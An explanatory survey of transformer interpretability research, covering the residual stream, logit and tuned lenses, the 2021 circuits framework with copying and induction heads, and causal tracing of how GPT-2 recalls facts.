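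## The residual stream: from refined guesses to a communication channel

When Geva and colleagues translated MLP values into words, they assumed that every layer adds its output to one running sum and that this sum can be read as words before the last layer. The idea of a running sum comes from image recognition, and the practice of reading it as words comes from a 2020 blog post. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues built their account of the transformer around this sum, which they called the residual stream.

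### From highways to a plain sum

Networks with dozens of layers used to train badly, often worse than shallower ones. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, addressed this by giving each layer a bypass:

$$y = T(x)\cdot H(x) + (1 - T(x))\cdot x .$$

$H$ is an ordinary layer. The "transform gate" $T$, a learned set of numbers between 0 and 1, determines how much of the output comes from $H$, and the "carry gate", $1-T$, determines how much of the input passes through unchanged. The idea came from the LSTM, an older network for sequences whose gates help preserve information over many time steps. In a 50-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the outputs changed mostly in the first ten or so layers, and many stayed nearly constant after that.

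A highway layer both transforms and carries its input, but it carries a vector to the next layer, whereas attention moves information from one position in a text to another.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) dropped the gates. Each block of layers computes $x + F(x)$ and applies a ReLU to the result. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, took the ReLU off the bypass too, which leaves only addition. Applying the formula block after block gives

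$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l) .$$

This algebraic identity holds only if nothing except addition acts on the running sum. He and colleagues tested the effect of other operations with a 110-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Halving both terms at each of its 54 blocks, which shrinks the original $x_0$ by a factor of more than $10^{16}$, raised the error from 6.61% to 12.35%. Replacing the bypass with a learned linear map gave an error of 12.22%, even though training could have set that map to leave the vector unchanged. They favored a plain sum because it made networks easier to train.

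In GPT-2 and most later language models, the final vector at a position is exactly the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all attention sublayers and MLPs at that position. This identity holds because these models normalise only the copy of the vector that each sublayer takes as input. It doesn't quite hold for the 2017 transformer, because Vaswani and colleagues normalised the sum after every addition.

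### Layers that refine an estimate

Researchers soon noticed that removing almost any single layer from a residual network reduced its performance only slightly. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) collected the evidence in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. By contrast, removing any layer from a 15-layer network without bypasses raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, the same as random guessing. Even shuffling the layers of a 110-layer residual network often did little damage, as long as each layer stayed among others of the same size.

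This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that each layer builds a new, more abstract representation from the previous one. Greff and colleagues proposed that neighbouring blocks estimate the same features, with each block improving on the previous estimate. If so, the errors of the early estimates should average zero. In a 50-layer network shown 5,000 images, the average error was close to zero in the first three of the four groups of blocks, but not in the last. Other researchers attributed the same findings to the model averaging the results of many shallow networks.

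### Reading a guess at every layer

In language models, this kind of refinement became visible with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. GPT-2 turns the last vector at a position into scores for the next token by normalising it and multiplying by an output matrix $W_U$. The lens does the same to the vector $h_\ell$ after any earlier layer $\ell$:

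$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell) .$$

The result is the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing. In the main example, the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, was given the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The first few layers often gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess appeared, which later layers adjusted. For example, after "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before settling on "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and then a comma, and the model never reached the correct "billion".

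Some of this convergence is guaranteed, since the lens and the model agree by definition at the last layer. But the guesses also make sense twenty layers earlier, which was not guaranteed. A model could do the same computation with its vectors rotated differently at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this: the bypass keeps vectors in the same coordinates by default, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

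The input seemed to disappear almost immediately in GPT-2, because after a single layer the vector already looked more like the final output than like the input token. Yet the model could still copy a rare word such as "plasma" from earlier in the text, so it must have kept the word in some form. Readers then pointed out that the claim relied on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on which of the two distributions comes first. With the order reversed, the jump after the first layer was much smaller, and the first "plasma" turned out to be very well preserved. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) similarly found that the bottom two layers of a 12-layer model with GPT-2's design move the input token from the directions that correspond to words to other directions.

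nostalgebraist stressed that the lens shows only part of what the vectors contain, and that it concerns what GPT "believes" after each step, leaving aside how it updates that belief within the step. Attention and the MLP are what happens within the step. The 2020 results are therefore silent on how the two share the work, although nostalgebraist did publish code in May 2021 for looking at their contributions separately.

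### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens also systematically favoured some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits.

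Belrose and colleagues argued that this bias is a reason not to call the lens's guesses beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't shift in a direction that an observer can predict, but anyone who knew the bias could predict how the guesses would change.

They traced the failures to two causes. The logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they added zero, but what those layers add may be far from zero on average. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned vector $b_\ell$ and a learned matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer:

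$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) .$$

Belrose and colleagues trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reproduce the model's final prediction rather than the word that came next, so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model had. The tuned lens made better predictions than the logit lens in every model family they tested, with much less bias. When they deleted from the model's vectors the directions that most affected the tuned lens's predictions, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately.

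In the lowest layers, a trained lens may show guesses that come from its own training rather than from the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B. At the first layer, over 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions, and the model later replaced almost 80% of these first-layer guesses. The paper describes them as statistical guesses by the model. But a lens trained to match the final prediction will fall back on common tokens whenever a vector contains little information about that prediction, whether or not the model is guessing.

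By 2026 it was also clear that middle layers hold a lot besides guesses at the next token. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a lens that estimates how a small change in a vector would affect the model's output at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, though neither word occurs in the prompt or the answer. If a vector also holds information for later layers and positions, "a draft of the next word" is too narrow a description of it.

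### The stream as a channel

By 2021, Elhage and colleagues had already moved away from the idea of a draft. Researchers often called the vectors in a transformer "embeddings", as if each one represented only its own token. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because they believed that the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. They described the stream as a "communication channel" that "doesn't do any processing itself" and that layers use to pass their results to one another. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding a vector to it.

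The linear reading step matters. In a residual network for images, a non-linear function acts on the sum itself or whenever a block takes it in. In a transformer, leaving normalisation aside, the first thing a sublayer does is multiply the sum by a matrix, so one can follow each layer's contribution separately. Take an early MLP with activations $a$ and output matrix $W_O^1$, which adds $W_O^1 a$ to the stream, and a later MLP with input matrix $W_I^2$. The later MLP computes

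$$W_I^2\, x = W_I^2 W_O^1\, a + W_I^2\,(\text{everything else in the stream}) .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ virtual weights. Each entry gives the strength of the direct link between a neuron in the early MLP and one in the later MLP, however many layers lie between them. A neuron here is one of the MLP's inner units, a key together with its value. Attention has virtual weights too, with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ as its three input matrices.

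Suppose the stream has only three numbers, and neuron A writes its activation times $(1, 1, 0)$. A later neuron with input weights $(1, 0, 0)$ has a virtual weight of 1 from A. One with input weights $(1, -1, 0)$ has a virtual weight of 0, so A can affect it only through a layer in between. Layers can therefore send different information to different later layers by using different directions or subspaces of the stream. Attention heads can do this easily because each reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions.

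Normalisation slightly complicates the derivation because it divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the whole vector. Its other steps are fixed linear maps or constants that can be merged into the neighbouring weights. When one layer writes something large, the division slightly shrinks everything else that the next layer reads from the stream. The stream is still an exact sum, but what a layer reads is linear only up to this shared factor.

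The logit lens is closely related, since it reads the stream with the output matrix $W_U$. But Elhage and colleagues concluded from the same structure that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". Since it is only a sum, they preferred to multiply out the weights and study the links between the parts that contribute to it. By contrast, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) cites the 2021 framework for a view of the transformer "centered on" the residual connections.

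### What the metaphors stand for

"Channel", "memory" and "bandwidth" are metaphors for exact properties of the residual stream. The stream is a channel because, within one position, a layer can affect a later one only through the sum. It is a kind of memory because a vector that a layer adds stays in the sum until another layer adds its negative. Its bandwidth is limited because a stream of $d$ numbers has at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so using more directions causes some interference.

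Only measurement can show whether a trained model runs short of room in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues expected bandwidth to be "in very high demand" because a model has so many neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are 100 neurons in earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and as many in later ones. But the number of neurons only indicates how much the model could write, and many neurons are inactive on any given text. Elhage and colleagues also found that the vectors for input and output tokens mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions in large models, which leaves most of the stream free for other uses. The 12-layer model that Oskin trained seems to have had room to spare, since its stream used only about a quarter of its width, and the same quarter at every depth.

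### Neurons and heads that delete

If space in the stream is scarce, a model would benefit from deleting information that later layers don't use. Elhage and colleagues reported "hints" that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this, and called it "memory management". In the example above, a neuron with input weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and output weights $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0)$ would cancel any positive amount that neuron A had written. Its input and output weights point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1. Elhage and colleagues saw very negative similarities in some MLP neurons. They also saw heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose matrix $W_O W_V$ has large negative eigenvalues, so they write back roughly the negative of part of what they read.

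They put this cautiously, in a footnote, and added that such parts might delete information only under certain conditions. Still, according to the paper's note on contributions, Nelson Elhage's evidence of neurons that manage memory helped shape the idea of the stream as a communication channel.

Later work has confirmed the pattern in the weights of MLPs, though it varies between models. In GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that almost all of the most frequently active neurons have nearly opposite input and output weights. Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 newer models with gated MLPs. In all of them, neurons in the early-middle layers tend to write in a direction similar to one they detect, and only those in the later layers tend to write in the opposite direction. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B removes the direction for "again", often where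 the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", but it sometimes strengthened that direction when "again" was a plausible next word. Weights alone don't show what a neuron does in a given text, and Gerstner and Schütze left experiments that switch neurons off to future work.

There is causal evidence from one small model that attention heads remove earlier heads' output from the residual stream. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked the output of one first-layer head in a four-layer transformer. The output stayed in the stream almost unchanged until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 90% of it. When the researchers kept that output out of the six heads' value computations, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally.

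However, the six heads may not have been removing information about the text. Judged by its direct effect on the output scores, the first head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" after "either on the top or on the", but it did the same when Janiak and colleagues gave it unrelated text. The example also shows that reading contributions straight off the stream can mislead, since a later layer may cancel what an earlier one wrote.

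### An inference by elimination

The terms "reading" and "writing" apply equally to attention and MLP sublayers, so they do not explain any division of labour between the two. Both sublayers apply a linear map to the stream and add something to it, and researchers who have looked for deletion have found signs of it in both.

The view that attention moves information and MLPs transform it comes from the separation between residual streams. Each position has its own stream, and if the streams only carry information, then only attention heads and MLPs can change a vector. Only the heads can bring in information from other streams, so moving information seems to be their role, and processing it seems to be left to the MLPs.

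The first step of this argument is sound if adding doesn't count as processing. That definition is generous, because a sum can rank a word first even if none of its terms does. The last step doesn't follow, because heads can do more than connect positions. For example, a head that cancels an earlier head's output changes what the stream contains.

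## The 2021 derivation of attention as information movement

Elhage and colleagues first showed that the attention heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the residual stream. They then asked what each head does, and answered that its "fundamental action" is moving information. A head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to it at another.

In its passage on information movement, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives as its main observation that the choice of which tokens a head moves information from is "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes the result. The derivation is exact, and in it the head also transforms the information it moves.

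### Two maps in one head

Once the attention pattern $A$ is fixed, the rest of a head's formula splits into three steps:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i .$$

Now write all the vectors as a table $x$ with one row per position. $W_V$ and $W_O$ act within each row and treat all rows alike. $A$ combines rows and treats all columns alike. Elhage and colleagues keep the two kinds of step apart with a notation called the tensor product, in which $P \otimes M$ means "combine the positions using $P$, and apply $M$ to each position's vector". The identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves its side unchanged. Read from right to left, the three steps are

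$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\; x .$$

Tensor products obey the rule $(P \otimes M)(Q \otimes N) = PQ \otimes MN$, so each side multiplies only with its own kind. The position side gives $\mathrm{Id} \cdot A \cdot \mathrm{Id} = A$, and the vector side gives $W_O \cdot \mathrm{Id} \cdot W_V = W_O W_V$. The whole head is therefore

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\; x .$$

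In ordinary matrix notation this is $A\,x\,(W_O W_V)^{\top}$, and the rule means that the left and right multiplications can be done in either order. A head's output is therefore the same whether it transforms every vector and then mixes the results, or mixes the vectors first and then transforms them.

This is an algebraic identity. $A$ mixes positions, and $W_O W_V$, the core of the OV circuit, acts on each vector in the same way wherever the head looks. The QK circuit supplies the scores that softmax turns into $A$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score for positions $i$ and $j$ is

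$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\, x_j .$$

Queries, keys and values no longer appear as separate objects. Elhage and colleagues write that running a model in this form would be "horribly inefficient". Most of their models are 768 numbers wide with 64 per head, so $W_O W_V$ has about 590,000 entries, while $W_O$ and $W_V$ kept separate have about 98,000 in total. They present little of the mathematics as new and assume other researchers had noticed most of it.

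In this notation, a head that only moved information would compute $A \otimes \mathrm{Id}$, and one that attended only to its own position would compute $\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O W_V$. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, calls $W_O W_V x_j$ the "message" that position $j$ contributes when another position attends to it, which makes clear that the head delivers something other than $x_j$.

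### Two tokens worked by hand

Take two positions with the vectors $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. At the second position, a head puts a weight of 0.75 on the first position and 0.25 on the second. If $W_O W_V$ is the identity matrix, the head's output at the second position is

$$0.75\,(1, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 1) = (0.75,\; 0.25) .$$

If $W_O W_V$ swaps the two coordinates instead, the output is

$$0.75\,(0, 1) + 0.25\,(1, 0) = (0.25,\; 0.75) .$$

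A plot of the attention weights would look the same for both heads. But after the head adds its output, the stream at the second position contains $(0.75, 1.25)$ with the first head and $(0.25, 1.75)$ with the other. The first head mostly brings over what the second position lacked, while the other mostly strengthens what was already there, even though it takes three quarters of its input from another position.

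### What a frozen pattern leaves out

The formula takes $A$ as given, but the head computes $A$ from the same vectors it moves. Elhage and colleagues address this with a thought experiment in which a model runs twice on the same text. Every head's attention pattern is recorded in the first run, and the second run uses these "frozen" patterns instead of computing new ones. If the model has no MLPs and we ignore normalisation, its scores for the next token in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

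The frozen model gives exactly the same output as the original on that text. On any other text its output can be wrong, because the original would have computed different attention patterns. In the two-token example, for instance, suppose the second position's query scores 1 against the first position and 0 against its own. Softmax gives weights of $e/(e+1) = 0.73$ and 0.27, and with an identity OV map the output is $(0.73, 0.27)$.

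Now double both vectors. With frozen weights the output doubles too, to $(1.46, 0.54)$. In the real head, each score is a product of two vectors, so doubling both multiplies it by four. The scores become 4 and 0, the weights 0.98 and 0.02, and the output $(1.96, 0.04)$. The second coordinate has dropped from 0.27 to 0.04 although every input has doubled, which no linear map could do. (In a full model, normalisation would cancel a uniform doubling before it reached the head, but the head responds just as non-linearly to the vectors it does receive.)

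Freezing attention patterns left an important part of the computation unexplained when researchers applied the technique to a large model. Anthropic's "attribution graphs" show how features inside a model influence one another on a particular prompt, with attention patterns frozen to keep those influences linear. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph showed a direct link from the "B" in the list of options to the "B" in the answer, but not why the model had picked that option. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that for many prompts, which heads attended where, and why, is "the crux of the computation".

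They recovered the missing part by writing each attention score as a sum of interactions between features at the two positions. The heads responsible for the "B" attended more to tokens that carried a feature for "correct answer", which another part of the model had already attached to 1945.

The identity guarantees only a weak form of separability, in which the effect of attending to a token, for a given attention weight, depends only on that token. The 2021 summary, as McCormick quotes it, makes a slightly stronger claim, that the QK and OV circuits are "two largely independent computations". Whether a trained model uses them independently is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests that it does not.

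In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer in which each unit could jointly learn what to move and which heads' patterns to move it along. They compared these with units that had to learn what to move without any information about the movement. The second kind were much harder to interpret and reproduced the layer no better, and sometimes considerably worse, except when very few units were active. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that where attention moves information and what it moves are probably coupled, though they ask readers to treat the work like a talk at a lab meeting. Some of their units attended only to the current token, which they took as a sign that attention heads do some purely local computation.

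### Heads that copy

To see what the two circuits learn in training, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two attention layers. The smallest has no layers, only an embedding matrix $W_E$ and the output matrix $W_U$, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Adding one attention layer gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) .$$

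Each term is a complete path from input tokens to output scores. The first is the model without layers, and each of the others goes through one head. The tutorial *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* uses ordinary matrix notation for the same terms, with the tokens $X$ in the middle, the attention pattern on the left and the OV product on the right.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded OV matrix of one head has about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry gives how much attending to one token changes the score of a possible next token. A matching QK matrix gives the attention score between each current token and each earlier one. Elhage and colleagues looked for the largest entries and found that most heads devote much of their capacity to copying. Attending to a token raises that token's score and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens. The QK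 circuit limits this copying to places where the token could plausibly come next.

Some of this copying is less literal. Many tokenisers store " Ralph" with its leading space as a single token, but split "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". These heads convert the token for a whole word into the token for its remaining letters, using an association learned in training.

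Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading billions of matrix entries. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of the expanded OV matrix means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues would be equally common. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues and counted as "significantly copying".

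They doubted the measure themselves. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make a token less likely to recur. For example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but attending to the first of its two tokens lowers that token's own score by 1. Positive eigenvalues therefore indicate copying "on average". The team also looked at how each token affects its own score, and at how often a token raises its own score more than any other's. These measures pointed the same way, as did reading the largest entries by eye, but none of them struck the team as a robust definition. The measures also overlap, since the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on their own scores.

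Copying is hard to define exactly. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the tokens themselves. This information helps the model predict pronouns and verb forms.

A copying head also changes the vector it moves. The eigenvalue test doesn't rule this out, because it compares input tokens with output tokens, and $W_E$ and $W_U$ map these to and from the residual stream. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, described the same heads in terms of features. A copying head reads a feature for *seeing* X and writes a feature that makes the model *say* X. A head that attends to the previous token turns X into "the previous token was X". If Olah's description is right, even the simplest copying head must change the role of what it moves, so that later layers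 can distinguish a word in the input from a word the model should produce.

### Heads that hold associations

Some large entries don't involve copying. One head attends from the token "K" back to "Israel" and raises the score of "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram and write it as Israel … K → nes. "Israel" doesn't contain "nes", so the head can't be copying it from the text, and the link between the country and its parliament is in the model's weights.

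That is a small piece of knowledge in a model that has no MLPs. It shows that attention *can* store associations, which refutes the claim that only an MLP could. We can infer little from it about a full transformer, because a model without MLPs can store what it learns only in its attention layers and embeddings.

The separation of the circuits is convenient for researchers, but it also limits what such a head can learn. Attending to "keep" has the same effect whatever the current token is. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". For source token $a$, current token $b$ and next token $c$, the head can represent only something like $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, with no term that depends on all three. Elhage and colleagues found such "bugs" frequently.

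A list of skip-trigrams is also an incomplete description of even a one-layer model. Softmax makes all visible tokens compete for weight, as noted in a footnote to the 2021 paper. Suppose "keep" scores 2 and every other token scores 0. "Keep" then receives a weight of 0.45 among ten visible tokens but only 0.07 among a hundred, so the same skip-trigram has a much smaller effect in the longer text.

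Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding what it means to query a large database, and they called its skip-trigrams "look-up tables". Geva and colleagues had described MLPs in much the same way a year earlier.

Heads in a large model with MLPs can change meanings too. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model completed it with "grand" (big). Features for "small" led to features for "large" through a limited set of attention heads. When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" on the query side of these heads, the model shifted to words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". The intervention shows that where the heads attend affects the answer. The claim that the heads themselves turn "small" into "large" rests on the attribution, which separates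 the contributions of attention, MLPs and the residual connection.

### Computing where to look

With two attention layers, the output of one head can become the input of another. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to whether the later head uses that output in its values, its queries or its keys. If it is in the values, and both patterns are frozen, the two heads combine by the same rule as before:

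$$(A^{2} \otimes W^{2}_O W^{2}_V)\,(A^{1} \otimes W^{1}_O W^{1}_V) = A^{2}A^{1} \otimes W^{2}_O W^{2}_V W^{1}_O W^{1}_V .$$

When two heads move information in sequence, their combined effect has the form of a single head, a "virtual attention head", with its own pattern and its own OV map. Elhage and colleagues note that moving information twice is still moving information. They add that this reduction fails when one head affects the queries or keys of another, because the first head then changes where the second attends. By their own account, then, movement doesn't cover everything attention does.

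In their two-layer model, virtual heads contributed little, and composition through keys mattered most. Its main product was the induction head. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Kamath and colleagues later used with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest version of the mechanism:

1. A head in the first layer attends from "Sally" to the token before it and adds to the stream at "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came before.
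2. At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer looks for a position whose *previous* token was "Aunt". It finds "Sally".
3. The OV circuit of that second head copies "Sally", which raises its score as the next token.

The first and third steps move information. The second step compares the current token with what the first head wrote at every earlier position, so the model has to compute which position to copy from.

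Elhage and colleagues tested the induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token that would come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that the heads carry out "a simple algorithm" that works for any pair of tokens, rather than relying on a memorised table of likely pairs. Carrying out this algorithm is computation in an ordinary sense, and the two-layer model does it using only attention.

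In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues also admit that the 2021 account of induction heads was vague, and they define an induction head more precisely by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. They then ask how much of a model's improvement in prediction as a text goes on comes from these heads. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most of this improvement as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models with MLPs.

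One diagram in the 2021 paper was meant to show how strongly each second-layer head depends on each first-layer head, but a bug in the team's software made it measure something narrower, which happened to highlight induction. Elhage and colleagues had concluded from it that most heads take no part in substantial composition. The corrected diagram, which they added later, shows more composition. The induction heads still depend on the previous-token head, but two of them also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

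Later research on production models found the same arrangement with more elaborate matching. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works on rhymes. At the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" and raises the score of a line break. Its QK circuit matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit copies the line break as a literal induction head would, and *HeadVis* places all of the "fuzziness" in the QK circuit. This supports the 2021 view that the OV circuit moves information.

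Another head in the same model picks out the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each saying that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, a country's vector and those of its own cities are somewhat similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, which steers attention away from the country's own cities. The head also does other things on ordinary text, and the researchers say they understand it only in part.

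In one case, Kamath and colleagues found that where attention heads attended largely determined the model's answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Each group writes different information into the residual stream. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in only these heads' queries changed the model's answer from yes to no. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour. The same heads also seem to respond to whether a sum such as 18 + 5 = 23 is correct.

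### The MLPs left out of the analysis

Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs from their models partly to isolate what was new about attention and partly because they had made much less progress with MLPs. They call this "a very dramatic simplification" and "a major weakness of our work". Their method could not explain the two thirds of a transformer's parameters that are in MLPs, and they expected it to explain even less than the remaining third because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

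The method carries over to an MLP only in part. In a one-layer transformer, the input to the MLP's neurons, before the non-linear function, is

$$a_{\text{pre}} = W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_I W_O^h W_V^h W_E\right) ,$$

where $W_I$ is the MLP's input matrix. This has the same form as the one-layer model's output, so one can read off how each token excites or inhibits a neuron, directly or through a head. The effect of the last MLP's neurons on the output scores is linear too. But the function in between, a smooth variant of ReLU called GELU, prevents researchers from multiplying the matrices on either side of it together. They would have to work out what each neuron represents.

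It is tempting to conclude that attention is the linear part of a transformer and the MLP the non-linear part. But attention became linear only because its pattern was frozen, and the same trick works on an MLP. For a given text, record which neurons are active at position $i$ and put a 1 for each of them, and a 0 for the rest, on the diagonal of a matrix $D_i$. Leaving out biases, an MLP with ReLU then computes

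$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = W_2\, D_i\, W_1\, x_i ,$$

which is linear once $D_i$ is fixed. (With GELU, the entries of $D_i$ are numbers between 0 and 1.) The difference is in how much a person can make of the frozen part. An attention pattern is easy to draw as lines between words, while $D_i$ has thousands of entries at each position, and Elhage and colleagues could rarely tell what any of them stood for. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, many of which respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

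The 2021 paper doesn't report as a finding either the claim that attention only routes information or the claim that MLPs do the computation. The phrase "fundamental action" comes close to the first claim, but the paper also describes heads that complete "Knesset", heads that search for a match, and heads that may delete information. It offers no evidence for the second claim because it left out MLPs. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues, including Olah, wrote that attention layers "conditionally move and process information".

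In a February 2023 update, Olah still called the lack of progress on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness. By then other researchers had found strong evidence that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, and the team was relieved to see this confirmed. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Olah's list of successes included the identification of a single neuron for the word "an".

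## Interventions that assigned roles in recalling facts

Elhage and colleagues had studied attention in models without MLPs, and the 2020 study of MLPs as memories hadn't tested whether MLPs hold facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) combined these lines of work in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They changed activations inside a model as it completed a factual sentence and observed how the answer changed. From the results, they proposed that MLPs recall the fact and attention copies it to the position where the model uses it.

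### Damaging the subject and repairing one activation

In this research a fact consists of a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (the city it is in) and an attribute (Seattle). The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and should continue with "Seattle". The method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save all its activations.
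2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The model still reads "is in downtown" but has lost most of the information about what is there.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one layer and position they put back the activation from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The effect of the restored activation is the probability of the right answer that it brings back:

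$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}) .$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for almost the same sentence. The probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% with noise. An activation that raised it to 46% would account for about half of the loss.

For the Space Needle, as for most facts, restoration helped in two places. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which is "le" because the tokenizer splits "Needle" in two. At that position the model has processed the whole name, but the mask hides everything after it. The vector at "le" therefore can't depend on the question, so whatever the MLPs add to it must be about the Space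 Needle in general.

Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27.0%. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention sublayer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time.

| Restored activations | Position | Largest average recovery (points) |
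|---|---|---|
| Whole vector after one layer | last subject token | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | last subject token | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | last token of the prompt | about 8 |

In a further test, they restored the whole vector at the last subject token but kept the MLP outputs of later layers at that position corrupted. Restoring a low layer now had hardly any effect, while restoring a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead had a much smaller effect. Restoring a low layer therefore seems to help because the MLPs in later layers process the restored vector.

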